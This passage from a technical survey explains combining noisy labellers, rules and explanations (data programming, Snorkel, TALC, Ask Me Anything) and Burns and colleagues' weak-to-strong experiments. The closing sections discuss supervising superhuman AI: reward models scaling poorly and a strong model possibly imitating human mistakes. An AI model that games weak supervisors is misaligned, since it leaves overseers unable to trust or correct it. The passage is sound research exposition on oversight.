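The method then has two stages. In the first, a label model estimates how often each function votes and how often its votes are right. In its simplest form, the model assumes that the functions' votes are independent given the true label and that all classes are equally common. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it uses the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable. It then outputs a probability for each label.

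Next, a final model trains on these probabilities. If the label model gives an email a 53% chance of being spam, the email's loss is 0.53 times the loss for the label "spam" plus 0.47 times the loss for "genuine". This email has much less influence on the final model than one with a 99% chance of being spam.

#### Examples on which every rule abstained

The final model can classify examples that no labelling function covers because its input is the text of the email, not the functions' votes. Emails that ask for a bank password often contain phrases such as "urgent" and "verify your account", and the model learns to associate these with spam. It can then recognise a spam email that contains only those phrases, even though every function abstained on it.

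This only works if the uncovered emails resemble the covered ones in relevant ways. If all the rules concern bank fraud, the final model may learn nothing about emails that sell fake medicine. The final model can also learn any consistent mistake in the rules' labels, as it could from a single teacher.

#### Measured results

Ratner and colleagues tested data programming on three tasks that involved finding relationships in text, such as whether a sentence says that a gene causes a disease. Each task already had labelling functions, which an older system applied in a fixed order, using the first label that any function produced. The table compares that system's approach with data programming, using the same functions. F1, scored out of 100, combines the share of reported relationships that are real with the share of real relationships that the model finds.

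| Task | Labelling functions | Examples with a vote | Examples with several votes | F1, first label | F1, data programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 40 | 29.4% | 1.4% | 35.1 | 37.0 |
| Genomics | 146 | 53.6% | 26.7% | 55.7 | 57.2 |
| Drugs and genes | 7 | 7.7% | 0.35% | 57.2 | 60.8 |

These results came from using hand-designed features. With an LSTM, an early kind of neural network for text, the gains were 3.1, 0.5 and 4.9 points. The gains are modest but consistent, and the news score would have won a 2014 competition.

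Settling conflicts between rules probably explains only part of the improvement. In the drugs-and-genes task, which had the largest gain, the rules contradicted each other on only about 4% of the examples that had a vote. On most of the others, only one rule voted, so the label model could change the confidence assigned to the label but not the label itself. Giving less weight to labels from unreliable rules may have mattered more than settling conflicts.

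The researchers also asked a handful of bioinformaticians to build a system that finds disease names in text. They had no labelled training set and wrote only labelling functions. In under eight hours, their system came within 10 F1 points of a model trained on clean labels. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) later turned the method into a general tool. In its user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster with the tool than with seven hours of labelling by hand, and the models performed 45.5% better on average.

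#### The guarantee and its conditions

Ratner and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, adding unlabelled examples improves the final model at the same rate as adding clean labels would, while the number of labelling functions stays fixed. In both cases, halving the error takes roughly four times as many examples. The simplified version of the proof assumes at least 2,000 functions, each of which votes on 30% to 50% of examples and is right 80% to 90% of the time. With m functions, it requires

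(356/ε²) ln(m/(3ε))

unlabelled examples to estimate the functions' accuracies with a typical error of at most ε. For 2,000 functions and an error of one percentage point, that is about 40 million examples. The full version covers any number of functions.

The experiments did not meet the simplified version's requirements. In the news task, all 40 functions together voted on only 29.4% of examples, so no single function could have voted on 30%. The results are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the method works in practice.

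The proof needs three more conditions. The votes must follow the label model's assumptions, including conditional independence in the simple version. Training must bring the final model close to the best result possible for that kind of model. Once the votes on an example are known, its other features must give no more information about the true label.

This last condition conflicts with one of the main reasons for training a final model, which is to classify emails on which every function abstained. If the condition held exactly, the words of such an email would contain no information about whether it was spam, and no model could do better than always guessing the more common class. The final model can do better only because the condition is false for these emails, so the theorem does not explain this benefit.

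### Sources that share mistakes

Real labelling functions often break the assumption of conditional independence. According to *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017), people often write functions with directly correlated outputs, and sometimes add a narrow rule to reinforce a broader one. Crowd workers can also make the same mistakes as each other, for instance when the instructions are misleading.

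A label model that ignores dependence between labellers counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a rule is right 80% of the time and votes "spam", which makes the odds of spam 4 to 1. Four exact copies of the rule add no information, so the correct probability is still 80%. But a label model that treats all five rules as independent multiplies the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and gives a probability of 99.9%.

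Copies also distort the estimates of reliability. Suppose one voter is 80% accurate and two identical voters are 60% accurate. The copies always agree, so their average product is 1, and each has an average product of 0.12 with the better voter. The three-voter calculation gives each copy a² = 1 × 0.12/0.12 = 1, or 100% accuracy. It gives the better voter a² = 0.12 × 0.12/1, so a is 0.12 and the accuracy is 56%. The label model would always follow the two worse voters, and more data would only increase its confidence in these wrong estimates.

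One remedy is to tell the label model which functions depend on each other. Ratner and colleagues let whoever writes the functions mark two as near-duplicates, or mark that one corrects the other, reinforces it or never votes on the same examples. This raised F1 by 2.3 points on the disease task. But 146 functions form 10,585 pairs, too many to check by hand, so *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* estimates the dependencies from the votes.

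Adding dependencies that don't exist can also cause errors. *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) found that these errors can be substantial even when the assumed structure looks sensible. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing one structure by considering a set of probability distributions compatible with the information from the functions. The method then gives a range for each label's probability.

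Another approach is to choose sources that are likely to make different mistakes. *SALUS* (2026) uses a label model to find wrong reference answers in datasets that pair questions with database queries. Its labelling functions fall into different categories and use evidence from the output of several AI agents. On 298 tasks with manually checked answers, the average correlation between functions from different categories was only 0.081. This is encouraging, but a few pairs could still be strongly dependent, and the average excludes pairs within the same category.

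### How much the label model matters

A more complicated label model does not reliably beat majority vote. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, compared four ways of combining votes on text classification. They trained a final model on the combined labels and then fine-tuned it on a small number of clean labels. The table shows percentage scores with 100 to 127 clean labels per task, using F1 for contracts and accuracy for the other tasks.

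| Method | Unfair contract terms | Chemical relationships | Voice-assistant requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 48.3 | 62.5 | 81.1 |
| Dawid-Skene | 47.7 | 61.0 | 79.7 |
| Snorkel | 46.2 | 61.7 | 81.1 |
| FlyingSquid | 23.2 | 60.6 | 75.1 |
| Clean labels only | 25.3 | 50.4 | 75.3 |

Majority vote came first or joint first on all three tasks, although its lead over Dawid-Skene and Snorkel was mostly within the variation between repeated runs. FlyingSquid did no better than clean labels alone on two of the tasks. The extra fine-tuning probably narrowed the differences between methods, so the table is a better guide to which method to use in practice than to which produces the most accurate labels. Zhang and colleagues used majority vote by default in their other tests because an earlier benchmark, *WRENCH* (2021), had found it to be one of the most consistent methods.

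This fits the arithmetic of voting. If three independent voters are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, weighting their votes optimally, with their exact accuracies known, beats majority vote by only 1.2 percentage points. A label model has to estimate those accuracies, and errors in its estimates or mistakes the voters share can easily lower accuracy by more than that. A label model is more likely to help when some sources are very poor, as in a crowd full of spammers.

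Better rules made a clearer difference. For the chemical task, the researchers changed some keywords and made seven functions account for the distance between two names in the text. The functions' accuracy when they voted rose from 55% to 63%. Before the change, a model trained only on clean labels needed about 800 of them to match the F1 of a model that also used the weak labels. After the change, the model trained only on clean labels needed about 1,600.

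That crossover point is a practical test of whether weak labels are worth using. It was below 200 clean labels on four of six older datasets, a number many projects could collect by hand, but above 1,000 on two of the new tasks, which have 31 and 77 classes. Weak labels therefore seem most useful for tasks that have many classes or need expert knowledge, where a few hundred clean labels help less.

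### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

A student can also combine its teachers' answers without a label model. If it trains on all of them mixed together, it learns how common each answer is, and choosing the most common one amounts to a majority vote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained 50-million-parameter language models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players below a certain rating, a number that summarises a player's results. The training data contained the moves and outcome of each game but not the ratings.

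The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500. Each rating is based on 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

The improvement depended on how the model chose its moves. A language model assigns a probability to each possible move, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one. If 60% of players find the right move in some position and the rest make various blunders, a model at temperature 1 blunders 40% of the time, while one near zero plays the right move.

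A perfect imitator at temperature 1 provably cannot beat the best of its teachers if every teacher is equally likely to label any position, because its average result is the average of theirs. A low temperature removes this limit if the most popular moves are better, on the whole, than the best teacher's. In the experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points per move on average and by more than 5 points in some positions, so much of the benefit came from avoiding mistakes at important moments.

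The teachers' mistakes also have to differ, or the majority will make them too. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the 1500 model failed. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 chose less varied moves than those rated up to 1000. Three datasets are weak evidence for this explanation, though. All three models were the same size, and the two successful ones reached about the same level, so a limit of around 1500 on what such a model can learn would produce the same pattern.

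Majority vote can work even when most teachers know nothing about a question. Suppose ten people each know a different subject and guess at random outside it. On a question with four possible answers, the one person who knows the subject answers correctly and the other nine guess, so the right answer gets 32.5% of the responses on average and each wrong one gets 22.5%. A student that sees enough similar questions can therefore learn the right answer in all ten subjects. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this skill selection, and distinguishes it from skill denoising, in which the student averages away errors, and from skill generalisation. The paper studies all three with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, and finds that several kinds of diversity in the training data help the student surpass its sources.

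## Combining imperfect explanations from several teachers

A label covers one example, while an explanation gives a rule that may apply to thousands. Someone who has just marked an email as spam can add "because it asks for a bank password" with little extra effort, and a program can then check every other email for the same sign. A labelling function has the same effect, but the teacher needs to know how to program to write one. With a written explanation, the teacher's rule may be wrong, and the program may also interpret it incorrectly.

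### Turning sentences into labelling functions

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, asked people to label sentences and give a reason for each label. One task was to decide whether a sentence implies that two people are married. A typical reason for answering yes was that "her husband" appears within three words of the second name. Their system, BabbleLabble, processes the reasons in four steps:

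1. A parser with 200 hand-written templates turns each explanation into every labelling function it could mean. "Right before", for example, could mean "immediately before" or "to the right".
2. Filters discard bad functions without using any more labels. One removes any function that gives the wrong label to the very sentence its author was explaining. Others remove functions that label everything the same way or duplicate another function.
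3. A label model combines the votes of the remaining functions.
4. A final classifier trains on the combined labels.

The filters mattered much more than the parser's accuracy. In the marriage task, the parser turned 30 explanations into 156 functions, of which only 10% were correct translations. The filters kept 19, and 84% of those were correct. Removing the filters lowered the average F1 score over three tasks from 46.6 to 31.2, while replacing the parser's output with perfect translations raised it only from 46.6 to 46.8.

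A perfect translation adds little because people's rules are rarely the best available. In 57% of cases, the researchers found a more accurate function by changing one element of a correct translation. One annotator's rule looked for "husband" just before the first name and was 13.6% accurate. A rule that looked just before the second name instead was 66.2% accurate.

The table compares 30 explanations with ordinary labels. Collecting 30 explanations took about as long as collecting 60 labels.

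| Task | F1, 30 explanations | F1, 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriages in news articles | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Proteins affected by an enzyme | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

Hancock and colleagues say this trains classifiers 5 to 100 times faster, but those factors compare the number of explanations with the number of labels. Since an explanation took twice as long to give as a label, the saving in time is about half as large, though still large for the marriage task. Two other details make the method look better. The explanations for the disease task were English translations of labelling functions from an earlier publication, so they were probably better than a newcomer's. The researchers also used between 773 and 2,796 clean labels per task to choose the training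 settings, although they did the same for the classifiers trained on ordinary labels.

The final classifier outperformed its combined teachers, with an average F1 of 46.6 compared with 42.3 for the label model. In the disease task, the classifier had learned to rely on phrases such as "could produce a", which none of the explanations mentioned.

### Classifiers that read the explanation

BabbleLabble's parser can skip unknown words, but it still fails to parse some explanations phrased in ways its templates don't cover. A language-guided classifier avoids this problem because it takes the explanation and the example together as input and predicts a label directly.

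*CLUES* (Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava, 2022) provides 36 real tasks for training and testing such classifiers. Each example is a row of a table, and one task is to tell whether a mushroom is poisonous from its odour, colour and other features. For most tasks, crowd workers acted as teachers by studying 15 or 16 labelled rows and writing at least two explanations each. They were then 64% accurate on new rows. Other workers, who saw only one teacher's explanations and no labelled rows, were 55% accurate. Those given the best teacher's explanations were about 70% accurate. Much of the teachers' knowledge was lost even when the reader was human. In tic-tac-toe, however, the readers beat their teachers by about 13 points, probably because they already knew the game.

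ExEnt, a classifier by Menon and colleagues, builds on a model trained to judge whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Given the explanation "a mushroom is poisonous if it has a pungent odour", ExEnt adds its "supports" score to the label "poisonous", its "contradicts" score to the other labels, and its "neutral" score equally to all labels. It repeats this for each explanation and averages the results.

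ExEnt learned from 20 tasks and then classified examples from 16 new ones using only their explanations. It did up to 18% better, in relative terms, than a model that saw no explanations. About half of the real explanations contained words such as "usually" or "often", and on artificial tasks with such words ExEnt did no better than the model without explanations.

### TALC

Averaging gives a confused explanation as much influence as a good one. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Multiple Teachers for Test-Time Adaptation of Language-Guided Classifiers*, proposed weighting the explanations with a label model instead. Their method, TALC, needs m explanations and n unlabelled examples of the new task:

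1. The classifier labels each example m times, once with each explanation. The result is an n-by-m table of votes. With 275 banknotes and 11 explanations, for instance, the table has 3,025 votes.
2. Expectation-maximisation fits a label model to the table. Each explanation has two weights, one for how often its votes match the unknown true label and one for how often it votes instead of abstaining.
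3. For each example, the model adds up the accuracy weights of the explanations that voted for each label, and outputs the label with the highest total.

The label model can be fitted to part of the batch and then applied to all of it. Average accuracy was 37.6% when the model was fitted to a fifth of the examples and 38.8% when it was fitted to all of them.

Wei and colleagues tested TALC on six CLUES tasks, with ExEnt as the classifier. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last two columns come from the paper's list of ExEnt's accuracy with each explanation alone. Cars and contraception have more than two classes, and the other tasks have two.

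| Task | ExEnt's averaging | Majority vote | TALC | Mean of single explanations | Best single explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged banknotes | 46.9 | 48.4 | 49.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 32.8 | 32.3 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Car quality | 10.7 | 17.6 | 16.5 | 14.7 | 42.8 |
| Contraception | 42.7 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 37.2 | 46.8 |
| Liver disease | 48.7 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Travel insurance | 31.9 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 39.8 | 77.1 |
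| Average | 35.6 | 36.0 | 38.9 | 38.2 | 57.2 |

TALC's average score is 3.3 points above that of ExEnt's averaging method and 2.9 points above that of majority vote. Nearly all of the gain over majority vote comes from tic-tac-toe and liver disease. But a single explanation picked at random would score 38.2% on average, only 0.7 points below TALC.

TALC also does worse than the best single explanation on every task. Of the three tests of success, only this one applies, because TALC combines a classifier's predictions without retraining the classifier. It therefore produces no student that could beat the combined answer or reach a ceiling. The test is demanding, because nobody can identify the best explanation without some clean labels.

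### Accuracy below chance

On any two-class task, always giving the more common answer scores at least 50%. TALC scored below 50% on all four two-class tasks, averaging 43.2%. Reversing all its answers would have raised the average to 56.8%.

Some scores appear to come from giving the same answer for every example. On travel insurance, TALC and five of the individual explanations scored 34.2%. Other language models repeatedly scored 65.8% on the same task, and the two numbers add up to 100%. According to *travel insurance xgboost*, an analysis of what seems to be the same dataset, about one-third of the customers had bought insurance, so a classifier would score 34.2% by predicting that everyone bought it.

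Tic-tac-toe shows the same pattern. Majority vote and three of the explanations scored 32.3%, and the language model T0 scored 67.7%. The dataset's description, reproduced in mldata's *uci-20070111 tic-tac-toe* (2007), gives 65.3% of all boards as wins for X, close to T0's score. TALC did better than 32.3%, but much worse than calling every board a win for X. Wei and colleagues don't report the class shares, but they mention a "huge label imbalance" in ExEnt's predictions.

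These results violate the assumption that most voters are better than chance. Of the 62 explanations for the four two-class tasks, 45 led ExEnt to the wrong answer more often than the right one. Combining such votes tends to lower accuracy further. If five independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

As in the three-voter calculation, a label model can't detect this from the votes alone. Explanations that always produce the same answer make the problem worse, because they agree perfectly and a model that gives each explanation a single accuracy weight will tend to set theirs high. Dawid and Skene's method could in principle discount such votes.

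Both the teachers and the classifier, ExEnt, made mistakes. One teacher wrote that most passengers who have not travelled abroad do not use travel insurance, which gave 77.1% accuracy. Another wrote that such travellers are more likely to take it, which gave 34.2%. At least one of them had drawn the wrong conclusion from the few rows they saw. Two other explanations used almost identical words to make the same point, that people who aren't frequent flyers don't take insurance. ExEnt was 65.6% accurate with one and 29.6% with the other, so the difference must come from how it processed them.

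A few clean labels would expose the worst failures. If a method is 34.2% accurate, checking 21 random examples will show more wrong answers than right ones about 93% of the time, and the user can then reverse the method's answers. Clean labels are also more useful for training here. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned ExEnt on four clean labels per task, it averaged 53.3%, and with 32 labels it averaged 59.5%. They regard this as an upper bound for TALC, because TALC is meant for cases with no labels.

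It is also unclear how much TALC's gains depended on labels. The researchers tuned the training settings for each task but don't say what data they used to choose them. The largest gain over majority vote was on tic-tac-toe, where they chose a learning rate of about 0.00000007 and trained for 40 passes through the data. A rate that small would normally leave the weights close to their starting values, so little of this gain may come from what the label model learned about the explanations.

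### Other classifiers and abstention

TALC works with any classifier that accepts an explanation as input. Wei and colleagues also tried three general language models from 2021 and 2022. They compared TALC with majority vote and with putting all the explanations in one prompt. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks.

| Classifier | All explanations in one prompt | Majority vote | TALC |
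|---|---|---|---|
| T0 (3 billion parameters) | 41.1 | 51.1 | 53.7 |
| OPT (2.7 billion) | 30.2 | 38.2 | 40.8 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 44.4 | 44.1 | 50.3 |

The gains over majority vote are again uneven. T0's gain comes entirely from liver disease, and OPT's entirely from tic-tac-toe. FLAN-T5's gain is more convincing because it improved by 7.8 to 16.2 points on each of three tasks.

Even these models rarely do better than always guessing the more common class. The repeated scores suggest that this class makes up about 55% of the banknotes, 66% of the travel-insurance customers, and 68% of both the tic-tac-toe boards and the liver patients. If so, TALC beat that guess in only one of 16 combinations of classifier and two-class task (FLAN-T5 on travel insurance, at 72.6%). These models are old and fairly small, and a current one would probably misread fewer explanations, but it would still need some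 way to tell which teachers had the facts wrong.

In the main experiment, ExEnt always chose a label, so TALC's abstention weights had no effect. Wei and colleagues therefore trained a version that could abstain when an explanation didn't apply. Accuracy fell for every method, from 35.6% to 14.6% for ExEnt's averaging, from 36.0% to 26.9% for majority vote, and from 38.9% to 32.5% for TALC. With averaging, the new version scored only 2.6% on tic-tac-toe, a two-class task, so it was probably abstaining on most boards and getting no credit for them. TALC lost the least because one explanation's vote is enough to give an example a label. The new version apparently could not tell when an explanation applied, and abstention is useful only if the classifier can do that.

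### Adding, removing and reversing explanations

More explanations did not always help. When Wei and colleagues used a random subset of the explanations, TALC's average accuracy fell as the subset grew from 30% to 50% of the total, then rose from 33.5% to 38.8% as they added the rest.

The best results came from keeping only the top 20% of explanations, ranked by how accurate each was alone. Accuracy fell when the researchers added the next-best explanations and recovered as they added the rest. They suggest that the label model needs many explanations before it can tell good from bad. That is plausible, but we can learn little about the label model from the success of the top 20%. For five of the six tasks, 20% is about two explanations, and it takes at least three to estimate the accuracy of each from how often they agree. The benefit must have come mainly from the ranking, which used clean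 labels.

Ranking without labels would be more useful. Wei and colleagues tried ranking explanations by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text, assuming that clearer explanations are less surprising. TALC again did best with the top 20%. However, the paper's appendix reports that explanations with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate, the opposite of what this ranking relies on, so perplexity is doubtful as a filter. For example, the travel-insurance explanation with the lowest perplexity, which compares how often richer and poorer people have travelled abroad, was only 23.1% accurate.

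Adding or removing a single explanation had a modest effect. Removing the most accurate one lowered the average by 1.3 points, and adding the least accurate one to the best three lowered it by 1.5 points.

Deliberate sabotage did more damage. The researchers reversed the labels of the three most accurate explanations for each task, so that "most college graduates have taken travel insurance" became a claim that most have not. TALC's average fell from 38.8% to 31.5%. A label model could in principle give the reversed explanations negative weights, but it can identify them only by comparing them with trustworthy ones, and there were few of those.

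On the car quality task, reversing the explanations raised accuracy from 16.5% to 21.4%. Two of the three best explanations for that task give reasons why a car is not "unacceptable", so reversing them gives reasons why it is. That would raise accuracy if most cars in the data are unacceptable.

### Prompts as votes

The same approach works when the voters are different prompts for one language model. A small change in wording can change a model's answer, so developers often spend a long time looking for the perfect prompt. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) instead combined the answers to several imperfect prompts.

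The method first improves the individual votes. To check the claim "John went to the park" against a passage, the model rewrites the claim as a question, such as "Did John go to the park?", and then answers it from the passage. Varying the worked examples and question styles produces three to six versions of this process, each with one vote. A label model then combines the votes.

Most of the improvement came from the rewriting. On three tasks, asking open questions instead of "true or false?" raised the average accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 41.7% to 71.5%. Open questions were also about a thousand times more common in a sample of its training text. With the full method, GPT-J matched or beat the published scores of the much larger GPT-3 on 15 of 20 benchmarks.

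Without rewritten prompts, combining votes could make results worse, as it did for TALC. On a task of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to, three ordinary prompts were 46.2% accurate on average, but both majority vote and the label model scored 38.5%. With rewritten prompts, the average was 74.7% and both methods scored 77.8%.

Combining good prompts can beat using the best one alone, which combining TALC's explanations failed to do. The comparison used labelled data to choose the best single prompt for each of 15 tasks. The label model beat that prompt on 13 tasks, tied on one and lost on one. Majority vote also beat it on 13.

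The label model itself added only about 1 point of accuracy over majority vote on average. More than half of the total gain came from RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where majority vote scored 66.0% and the label model 75.1%. This fits the 2025 comparison by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in which complicated label models did not reliably beat majority vote.

The exception on RTE depended on accounting for shared mistakes. A label model that treated the five prompts as independent scored 65.1%, slightly below majority vote. The higher score came from a version that first looked for prompts with linked errors. Linked errors are expected when every vote comes from the same model. If two prompts are each 60% accurate and err independently, both will be wrong on 25% of the questions that at least one gets wrong. Arora and colleagues measured this overlap at 40% to 42% for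 their first sets of prompts. Changing the template reduced it only slightly more than changing the worked examples did, so rewording alone may not make the prompts' errors different enough for voting to correct them.

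## The experiment in which small language models taught large ones

Combining votes requires several teachers, but Burns and colleagues used only one, a small language model, to train a much more capable student. A small model's mistakes are systematic, so averaging over many examples won't remove them. The researchers wanted to know whether the student's pretraining would lead it to the right answers anyway.

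### The procedure

All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. The largest, GPT-4, took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The paper calls some of the small ones "GPT-2-level", but GPT-2 itself was not among them.

The experiment compared the three models that define PGR: a small teacher, a large student and a copy of the large model trained on clean labels. For each language task, Burns and colleagues split the training examples in half, keeping related questions together. The teacher trained on clean labels for the first half and then labelled the second half for the student. Its labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct. The researchers decided when to stop training the student by checking how well it matched the teacher on examples held back from training, so this check needed no clean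 labels.

While developing their methods, the researchers checked results against clean labels many times, so they could have chosen methods that happened to suit those tests. To guard against this, they did not use GPT-4 or about half of the language datasets during development.

### Three kinds of task

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%.

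In the chess setting, the model read the moves of a game up to a certain position and had to produce the best next move. The teacher and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles.

The third setting used OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT, in which people had compared pairs of responses. The model scores each response and predicts that people will prefer the one with the higher score. Developers call this a reward model and use its scores to train a chat assistant by reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues tested only the reward model's accuracy and did not train an assistant with it.

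The table shows the PGR when the student simply trained on the teacher's labels.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | ChatGPT preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical PGR | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student are close in size | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls | Little change |

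With a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination of model sizes and tasks, even though the training rewarded them for matching the teacher.

The chess results are weaker than they appear from the PGR. A model that had read many chess games in pretraining could already solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Some students trained by much weaker teachers beat those teachers but solved fewer puzzles than they could have without the training.

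The preference results matter most for supervising advanced AI, and Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They list as an open question why preferences were so much harder than the language tasks.

### How much the students copied

Students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were right, so they must have shared some of the teachers' errors. If a teacher is 70% accurate and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must be wrong on at least 10% of the questions. Some of this overlap may come from questions that both models find hard, but changes in accuracy during training suggest that students also copied their teachers' errors. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the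 student had seen all the training examples once.

Stopping training at the best moment raised the PGR on language tasks by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by about 0.10 compared with stopping according to the teacher's labels. On preferences the gain was about 0.05. Finding the best moment requires clean labels, so Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and use it only to measure how much performance is lost by stopping at another time.

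Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. A separate body of theory addresses why a student can outperform the teacher it copies.

### The confidence loss

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagrees. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the student's probability of "yes", w the teacher's probability, and f̂ the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. The auxiliary confidence loss is

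loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂),

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and α sets how much weight the student's own answer gets. This is the same as training the student towards a single target, (1 − α)w + αf̂.

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 and the teacher gives it 0.30. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.30. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student still moves towards the teacher, but less far. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in "yes" despite the teacher's disagreement.

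Over the first fifth of training, the researchers gradually raised α from zero to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the threshold for rounding so that exactly half of the answers in each batch became 1. This stops the student from reinforcing the same answer to every question, but it requires knowing how common each answer is and is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. The balancing made little difference in most cases but helped a lot in a few.

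With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The paper also reports a PGR of nearly 0.8 for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher, up from about 0.5 without the confidence loss. On many datasets, the student came close to its ceiling. It improved mainly by copying fewer of the teacher's mistakes, and in a few cases it matched the true answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

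Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. That makes sense, because the method reinforces the student's existing predictions, right or wrong, and a student that is worse at the task makes more wrong ones.

### Bootstrapping and unsupervised fine-tuning

On chess puzzles, student models learned well from teachers only slightly smaller than themselves, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large size gap in several small steps. In this method, called bootstrapping, the smallest model teaches a somewhat larger one, which then labels new puzzles for the next model, and so on up to the final student. They used two intermediate models.

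Bootstrapping improved the PGR on chess, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on preferences. On those tasks, a larger gap between teacher and student had not lowered the PGR, so there was less to gain from smaller steps.

For preferences, it worked better to first train the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the dataset, without showing it which responses people preferred. The aim was to make the relevant knowledge more prominent in the student before training on the weak teacher's labels to draw it out. This unsupervised fine-tuning raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. However, people or stronger models had written some of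 the responses, so the student may have picked up useful information from the text itself.

Another experiment suggests that weak labels can improve a student's internal representation of a task more than they improve its answers. The researchers used clean labels to train a linear probe, a very simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Across several language tasks, the probe was 72% accurate on the original pretrained model and 78% accurate after the model had trained on weak labels. A model fully fine-tuned on clean labels was 82% accurate. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. Because the probe needs clean labels, this doesn't solve the original problem, but it shows that the student's activations contained information that its answers didn't reflect.

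Burns and colleagues tried many other methods that brought no significant improvement, including restricting how much the model's parameters could change, using a loss designed for noisy labels, and training the student to give consistent answers to rephrased questions. They did not tune these methods thoroughly, so better versions might still work.

### Teachers with simulated mistakes

In the appendix, Burns and colleagues test whether the kind of mistakes a teacher makes matters, as well as how many it makes. For the first test, they took a mid-sized model's internal activations on science questions. These activations are long lists of numbers. The teacher and student were both linear classifiers, but the teacher received only the first part of each list, while the student received all of it. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's answers exactly by ignoring the rest of the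 list.

Large models trained on small models' labels barely improved on their teachers. When the researchers instead randomly flipped correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the teachers' labels, the students became much more accurate than the labels they learned from. When they added random flips to one small model's labels, the student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, because it averaged away the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones.

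They then fine-tuned language models on labels with different patterns of mistakes but the same error rate as a real small teacher. One version put the wrong labels on the longest questions, and another on the shortest. Others put them on the questions where the ceiling model was least certain, or where it was most confidently right. The PGR varied widely between these versions. Students very quickly learned to make mistakes on the longest questions, but when the mistakes were random, their accuracy often kept improving throughout training. With a real small model as the teacher, the student typically became more accurate first and learned the teacher's mistakes later.

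A human teacher might be reliable on easy questions and useless on hard ones. To study part of this problem, the researchers trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest puzzles they did about the same as before fine-tuning or slightly worse. Even a teacher who makes no mistakes may not teach the student anything about problems too hard for the teacher. Large models did better on some of the language tasks, where training on easy examples often helped with harder ones.

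### Two differences from supervising superhuman systems

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the problem it stands for.

The first is imitation saliency. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. If people train it on their own judgements, it may learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the best answer it can find. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models, so those mistakes may have been unusually hard for it to copy.

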